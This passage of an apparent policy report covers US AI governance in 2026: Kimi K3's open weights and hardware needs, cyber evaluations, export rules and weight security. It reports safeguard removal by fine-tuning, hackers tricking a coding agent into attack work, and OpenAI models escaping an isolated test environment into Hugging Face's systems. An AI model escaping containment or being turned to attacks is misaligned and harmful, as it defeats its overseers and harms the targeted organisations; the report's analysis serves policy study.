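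The administration finished the details of the framework in August but did not publish them. Few companies attended the briefing, and smaller developers worried that the rules would favour the largest ones, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description is fair if developers expect another letter for declining to take part, but nobody outside the process can tell how much pressure officials apply.

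Members of Congress and Anthropic have proposed firmer rules. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November that would make NSA review compulsory. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what grounds.

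| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Available; no court ruling on its use against hosted models | Commerce, immediately | Risk of military-intelligence use, as Commerce judges it |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; details unpublished | Nobody; participation is voluntary | None |
| American AI Security Act | Before House committees | The government, through a 30-day review that it could extend by 30 days | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
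| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with members of Congress | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. Anthropic's draft would further limit the grounds to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic's draft would have made the June shutdown very difficult, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that Amazon's discovery threatened damage on that scale. Congress may not pass either proposal soon. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that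 divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced further commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The quoted commitments cover how the companies supervise their models and don't restrict Commerce's power to send another letter.

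## Published weights: Kimi K3

The Commerce Department was able to cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic held the weights. On 27 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that scores close to Fable on many tests. Anyone can download them, and neither Moonshot nor a government can recall the copies.

### What a download changes

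If the insurer downloads K3 and runs it on its own machines, it needs no account, so nobody checks who owns it or what nationality its staff are. A Chinese-owned company that Anthropic refuses to serve can download the same file. Moonshot never sees the insurer's claims and can't limit its requests, block any of them or retire the version it has tested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting and a model that no provider can change among the benefits of open weights. It also describes how the developer permanently gives up the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model.

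The insurer can also fine-tune K3 and keep the result, though the computing is expensive. Training that adjusts every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. For K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 318 Nvidia H200 accelerators with 141 gigabytes each. Training an adapter takes far less memory.

The same methods remove safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it on examples of refusals, and someone who has the weights can train it on examples of compliance instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so hosted models have this weakness too. But OpenAI can inspect the training data, delete the tuned model or close the service, and nobody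 can do that once the model is on someone else's computer. Whoever runs it there can also leave out external filters, such as the classifiers that separate Fable from Mythos.

### The licence and the hosts

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and at first offered it only through its own products and API. It then put the weights on Hugging Face, which could remove them from its site but could not delete the copies people have already made. Moonshot did not publish all the training data or every part of the training process, so outsiders can run and adapt K3 but can't reproduce it from scratch.

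The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model without paying a fee. Its only general limit on use is that users must obey the law. Two further conditions are aimed at large companies.

One condition of K3's licence applies to companies that sell access to language models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. They need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot therefore gets to approve nearly all of K3's larger hosts. It had less control over the previous generation, Kimi K2. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K2's licence added only a rule about displaying the model's name.

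K3's licence keeps that rule as its other condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt only if no third party receives the model's outputs. The insurer is exempt if it uses K3 only to sort claims for its staff. If K3 also writes letters to policyholders, and the policies bring in more than $20 million a month, the insurer may have to display the name. It can avoid this requirement by buying access to K3 from a host that Moonshot has certified.

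The licence matters to companies that Moonshot can find and sue, such as Amazon, but a criminal group that runs K3 can ignore it.

Companies quickly began hosting the model. Willison counted seven hosts on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day of the release, most charging Moonshot's own price. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eleven, including Moonshot, Amazon Bedrock, Databricks and Together AI. Microsoft's customers can buy K3 through another host, Fireworks AI, in API formats compatible with OpenAI's, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

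Customers of these companies again have an account that the host can close. But switching hosts takes much less retesting than switching models, because every host starts from the same weights. Artificial Analysis measured the hosts' accuracy at 95% to 101% of its reference version's. Some hosts limit prompt length or add their own terms. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to use Moonshot's models or their outputs to build competing models, a ban that Moonshot's public licence does not contain.

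### How many chips K3 needs

The computing power K3 needs limits its use more than the licence does. As with Llama 3.1 405B, the memory required is the number of weights times the space each one takes. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least ten of them to hold the weights.

The real file is larger. The cloud company Hyperstack measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which takes twelve H200s to hold. K3's 4-bit format adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model probably use more than 4 bits.

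K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It consists largely of blocks called experts, 896 in each layer, and each layer uses only 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always active. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model uses 104 billion weights per token, under 4% of the total. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts and the chips have to keep all of them in memory.

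H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice K3 needs two servers, which have 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes this setup. The weights took up 102.75 gigabytes on each chip, which left about 38 for everything else. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its instructions for K3, titled *Kimi K3*, list the same two-server setup as verified. However, the Hugging Face user had to switch to a rival program, SGLang, because a fault in vLLM's test version made the program run out of memory while loading.

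K3 can also run on a single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Hyperstack got it running on 32 older H100s, which the official instructions didn't list, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rents out H100s, so it had a reason to show this, but the result means that owners of older chips can run K3 if they have enough of them.

Smaller models need much less. *SGLang AMD Cookbook* (jhinpan, 2026) gives the file sizes of three that Chinese developers published earlier in 2026. The table compares them with K3 and a hypothetical version of K3 at 8 bits per weight.

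| Model | Size of the weights | H200s needed to hold them | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 555 GB | 4 | 1 |
| GLM-5, 8-bit version | 705 GB | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 752 GB | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 12 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |

*Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, confirms that one server can run K2.5. Much smaller models fit on a single consumer graphics card. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models of that size matched the performance of the leading models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

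### Serving many users at once

Enough memory to hold the weights is enough to answer one person, but a company with many users needs more. The model saves intermediate results for the tokens it has already read so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations under way. If the insurer's two servers had 600 gigabytes left after loading K3 and each conversation needed 3 gigabytes (an assumption), they could handle at most 200 conversations at a time. The real limit would be lower because the calculations also take up memory.

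K3 reduces this problem by keeping a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers, instead of a cache that grows with every token. Only the other 24 layers need a growing cache, which helps make prompts of up to a million tokens practical.

Hosts spread a model over more chips than its weights require. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running K3's predecessor on 128 H200s. Each chip held a smaller share of the weights, which left more room for caches and let the system process more requests together.

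Large batches matter especially for a mixture of experts. K3 picks 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each expert handles one token in 56 on average. With a single user, a chip fetches an expert's weights from memory to process one token, whereas with 560 simultaneous users the same fetch would serve about ten. A busy host therefore uses its chips far more efficiently than the insurer could with a few dozen employees.

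This explains why the recommendations differ so much. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for one copy of the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, which concludes that hosting K3 is impractical for most engineering teams. Fireworks sells the alternative to self-hosting, but its point about idle chips is sound. Someone who needs secrecy more than efficiency, such as an intelligence service or a criminal group, could still run K3 on 16 chips.

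### What British and American testers found

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking skills a week after Moonshot released the model's first version. The weights were not yet public, and the institutes ran only a few tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied partly on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The stages range from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. K3 never reached the final stage,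 while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network that AISI had used for Mythos.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in 10 attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

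One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%, so K3's reliability is very uncertain. The success itself matters more, because it implies that K3 could compromise a small, poorly defended company network without human help, at least when it starts inside the network. Real networks may be harder, since the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers had deliberately included. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

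The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so an attacker without special approval gets much less from those models than the results suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. Although K3 is weaker at hacking, it may well be more useful to someone who can't pass Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetting.

### How far open models trail

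Researchers measure how far open models lag by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, found that for January to late May 2026 the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figure is approximate. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5. But the index's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score. Part of that uncertainty probably affects all the models in the same direction, so their ranking is more certain than the margins suggest, but a difference of a few points can still change the estimated lag by months.

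AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, its nearest match was Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

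| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, before K3's weights came out | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It concluded that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosts that serve them badly.

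For the insurer, K3 would probably have been a good substitute for Fable. In Moonshot's published results, K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming test, and Fable 5 scored 70.0. K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but on 35% of those jobs Fable's safeguards had passed the work to a weaker model. On a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5, well below Fable's 53.3. None of these tests involves insurance claims, so the insurer would still have to test K3 on its own claims.

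The lag also determines how long vetted access to Mythos protects anyone. With a lag of six or seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview by October or November 2026. AISI warns against such a forecast because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had seen, and open developers may take longer to repeat it. Still, there are signs that they are getting closer. In late October, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, since a fix shows where the flaw is, but such attacks leave defenders little time to update.

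### The case for and against restricting open weights

The argument for restriction starts from Shevlane's point that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one. AISI calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities, and more people can exploit these models as chips get cheaper. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argued that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

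Supporters of open weights reply that hospitals need these models too. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, pointed out that his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. The example supports having local access to a capable model in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

Gomes makes a different objection, that restrictions move the risk elsewhere. If people can't get open models legally, he expects them to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of security managers knew or suspected that their employees used banned AI tools. This indirect evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a ban on open weights or whether they would include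 the most dangerous users.

His argument about dependence is stronger. By the count he cites, only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, and most countries can't train an advanced model. Without published weights, they would have to rent access from a few American and Chinese companies, on terms that could change overnight, as the June order showed. Woodward and Rogoyski, who advise smaller countries to keep open models in reserve, now think these models are both more capable and more politically vulnerable than people commonly assume.

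Part of the exposure comes from the US government. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when it released the weights, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. These accusations concern how Moonshot made K3, so they could justify action against the company even if the model were harmless. On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter urging the government not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Within a day, 50 companies had signed, including OpenAI and Google. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips used to run such models, backed the campaign. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and neither did Amazon.

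The government's voluntary review of new models has reportedly left out open ones so far. By the irreversibility argument, officials should review open models first, because nobody can switch them off after release, as a company can with a closed model.

A US ban on K3 would mainly work through its hosts, most of which are American. Their customers would have to find a foreign host or run the model themselves on the equivalent of two H200 servers. Users who already had the weights and the chips could keep running it, lawfully if they were outside American jurisdiction. The ban would do little to stop criminals from using K3, and it wouldn't stop Chinese developers, who made K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from publishing more models.

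Governments and developers have much more control over the next model. Beijing could forbid Moonshot to publish a successor's weights, or Moonshot could withhold them to earn more from its API. Artificial Analysis already recommends a newer release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, over K3. An insurer that downloaded K3 in July can use it for as long as it likes, but to keep up it needs somebody to publish another model.

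## Secret weights: the US licence rule that was never enforced

Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the most advanced secret weights abroad, with exceptions for allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department decided not to enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026.

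### What a copy gives away

Anyone who obtains a copy of secret weights no longer depends on the developer, just as someone who has downloaded K3 doesn't depend on Moonshot. The developer can at most sue. Distillation, by contrast, gives a lab only a different model, which may be worse than the original.

The developer can deliberately hand over a copy of the weights. A cloud company that hosts the model may be able to do the same, although its contract presumably forbids it. An employee of either company can smuggle a copy out, and a hacker can steal one. Export law mainly restrains the companies, because they have a business to lose. Developers depend on security to stop disloyal employees and hackers.

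### Which weights needed a licence

BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), it contained the first US export controls on AI models. These controls applied to weights, under a new classification called 4E091, but not necessarily to a model's design or supporting code.

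The control covered secret weights if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model, including any fine-tuning. BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted a closed model if someone had published an open one trained with more operations, presumably because an adversary could then simply download the stronger model. If C is the number of operations behind the closed model and C_open the number behind the largest open one, the control applied when

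C ≥ max(10²⁶, C_open)

Companies could also fine-tune published weights and keep the result secret without coming under the control. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the extra training could use up to 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria for control. Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research institute, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that training such a model would take more than $100 million worth of computing.

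BIS treated the number of training operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, but K3 suggests that a strong model can fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, several times what developers of open models have usually reported. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights secret, the control would probably not have covered them, even though K3 comes close to Fable on many tests.

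The rule also applied to weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. Simpson Thacher pointed out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company in China. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this requirement or comply with it.

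### Three tiers of countries

BIS sorted countries into three tiers and set limits on chips as well as weights. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules.

| Tier | Who was in it | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | Almost no restrictions | Generally no restrictions |
| 2 | Most other countries | 26.9 million TPP per company per year without a licence; licences likely up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | Probable refusal, unless a US or allied company sent them to a secure facility |
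| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Probable refusal | Probable refusal |

The 18 allies included Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Israel, Singapore and several NATO members were in Tier 2. As with Anthropic's ownership rule, the parent company's location also mattered, so a company in Germany with a parent in a Tier 2 country did not count as Tier 1.

An H100 scores about 16,000 TPP, so a Tier 2 company could have bought about 1,700 of them a year without a licence. That is more than enough to run a large model, since K3 runs on 32. Assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, 1,700 chips would take 4.7 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Tier 2 country's whole allocation, about 49,000 H100s, would take two months. Companies that stayed below the licence-free limit could therefore have run large models but would have struggled to train one that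 the weights control covered.

American cloud companies could apply for general approval to build data centres abroad, instead of requesting a licence for each shipment. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 25% outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

### The case for the rule and the objections

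BIS argued that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to get around earlier chip controls. It thought weights carried an even greater risk, because someone who has copied them can send them anywhere instantly. Controlling weights alone would not have been enough, since a company that couldn't obtain a model might train its own if it had enough chips.

Under the BIS rule, a cloud company could also share the blame for an illegal export if a foreign customer trained a controlled model on chips rented from it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask whether such customers meant to export the model. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who also spoke to ChinaTalk, thought a broader aim was to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States.

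Industry and foreign governments objected mostly to the limits on chips. Nvidia and its competitor AMD argued that the rule could push countries to buy Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Brad Smith of Microsoft told a Senate hearing that 120 nations had learned they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. The companies stood to lose sales, and Nvidia's argument depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have filled the orders.

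The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1, although companies expect to move equipment freely within the EU's single market. A spokesperson said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. None of these objections concerned the weights control, which would not yet have affected anyone.

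### Eighteen months in limbo

On 13 May 2025, Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and promised a replacement. Commerce had only announced that it would rescind the rule, although ABC News reported that it had already done so. The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

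This caused confusion about older controls. The Diffusion Rule had moved an existing licence requirement, for advanced chips going to companies with Chinese parents, to another part of the EAR. Because BIS was not enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) described in June 2026. Pillsbury, another law firm, wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the change legally counted as a rule.

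A draft replacement in early 2026 would have required the foreign owners of very large chip clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure too. Commerce withdrew the draft within weeks, Tom's Hardware reported in *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips.

### What US law now requires

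The November rule abolished the country tiers, classification 4E091 and the claim over weights trained abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The EAR therefore no longer have a separate category for the weights of advanced models, and only the general rules remain.

Under those rules, an American developer could probably send closed weights to a data centre in Germany without a licence. It would still need one to send them to a country under a near-total embargo, such as North Korea, or if it knew that they were for Chinese military intelligence. Oddly, an exporter needs a licence to sell an H200 to an ordinary company in Beijing, but might not need one to send that company the weights of a model that runs on H200s.

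Commerce could close this gap in a day by sending the developer an "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Its legal case would be stronger for weights than it was for prompts. The November rule adds a partial control by requiring chip suppliers to get a licence if they know that buyers will use the chips to provide large amounts of remote computing to train or supply models for Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that the repeal does not broadly lift controls.

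Anthropic has its own reasons not to sell Claude's weights to a competitor in Beijing, so the missing category may matter more for copies that developers place in foreign data centres to serve customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a US company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to such a data centre unless the site met security standards. BIS abolished that condition along with the rest of the rule.

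### Theft

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each is defined by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
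| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The measures aimed to stop criminal groups, but not states that specifically targeted the company. This level of protection corresponds roughly to level 3.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, including measures against theft. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover much more than security, and they rate companies' promises rather than their conduct. The study also found many of the promises too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates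 its own policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its best closed model's weights. The best-known leaks, of LLaMA and Stable Diffusion, were of models that their developers were already sharing or planned to publish. In 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's answers. This is weak evidence that the labs didn't have Claude's weights, because a lab with the weights could have generated the answers itself. Still, the public might never find out about a thief who used a stolen model in secret.

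Attempted break-ins are becoming cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign by Chinese state-sponsored hackers that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The hackers tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a full attempt by an AI at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. It also found that attacks by current models are fairly easy to detect.

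### Limiting outgoing data

A thief who gets into the right server still has to get a very large file out. Developers can make this slow by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. A file of S bytes takes

t = 8S / r

seconds to send at r bits per second. K3's weights, at 4 bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
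| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days |

The provider can still serve customers under a low bandwidth limit because answers are tiny compared with weights. If a token takes four bytes of text, 10 megabits per second can carry about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for about 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each, before technical overheads. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind along with its other security measures for Opus 4.

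The thirteen-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. A careful thief could hide the file in normal traffic, but at 1% of a 10-megabit limit the transfer would take three and a half years. By then, published models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. Storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 4 would halve the time but make the model worse.

The limit also has to cover every way the weights could leave. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems, partly through a previously unknown vulnerability. Developers also need fast connections to deliver new models to their cloud partners, and a thief who gains control of such a connection could bypass the limit. An employee could also carry the weights out by hand, because 1.4 terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.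 To prevent that, a developer has to restrict which employees can read the weights and have a second person approve each access.

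## Rented computing power: the US remote access rule of November 2026

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights still needs accelerators to run it. Chinese companies need a US licence to buy the most advanced ones, even for delivery outside China, but for years they could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The United States restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. Suppliers and owners of advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre abroad gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100s.

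### Renting chips instead of buying them

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model on 1,000 H100s. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners buys the chips, installs them outside Kuala Lumpur and rents the Shanghai company access to them. The Shanghai company's engineers log in remotely, upload their program and training data, run the training and download the finished weights weeks later. The chips stay in Malaysia, and no Chinese company ever owns them.

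BIS's guidance suggested that nobody needed a licence for this. Its opinions on cloud computing, which were also relevant to the Fable order, put rented computing capacity outside the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. That reasoning is harder to defend when someone can produce an advanced model in a few weeks on rented chips.

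Demand for chips moved to China's neighbours as the US tightened its controls on sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to an article in National Law Review (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but by the article's account there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them seemed to be legal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

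### Megaspeed

The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, provides Chinese companies with computing power from chips in South-East Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The article says Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence whatever the law on renting computing power.

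The US Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed the main steps of their investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal case. Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there. Malaysia is investigating whether chips brought into the country have since left. The US departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

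Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the new rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. Nvidia brought him back later in November, after President Trump lobbied for his return. Neither his resignation nor his return is evidence of where the chips went.

The affair also exposed a dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's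 new official term for AI.) BIS still decides the licence applications, although it may have been reluctant to act.

If Megaspeed did smuggle chips, it broke rules that already existed, so the case is a weak argument for restricting rentals. But a rental business gives a company a good reason to import thousands of chips, and outsiders can't easily check whether the chips are still in the building.

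### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. The section restricts renting indirectly, by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides certain companies with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of all the chips those companies can use. The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

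BIS can apply the rule to chips that are already installed because it treats a change of use as a transfer. If the Malaysian company has served only local customers and then rents 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company, it has made an "in-country transfer", even though the chips have not moved. It needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the hardware, and so do American operators abroad.

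The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. As National Law Review points out, chips installed there have not been exported, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. The Shanghai company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, if an American provider accepted it as a customer.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share computing resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. An operator with 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore would exceed the limit if it let Chinese customers use all of them as one pool. WilmerHale says the calculation counts the access that covered companies receive, which suggests that BIS adds up the use of several Chinese customers at one site.

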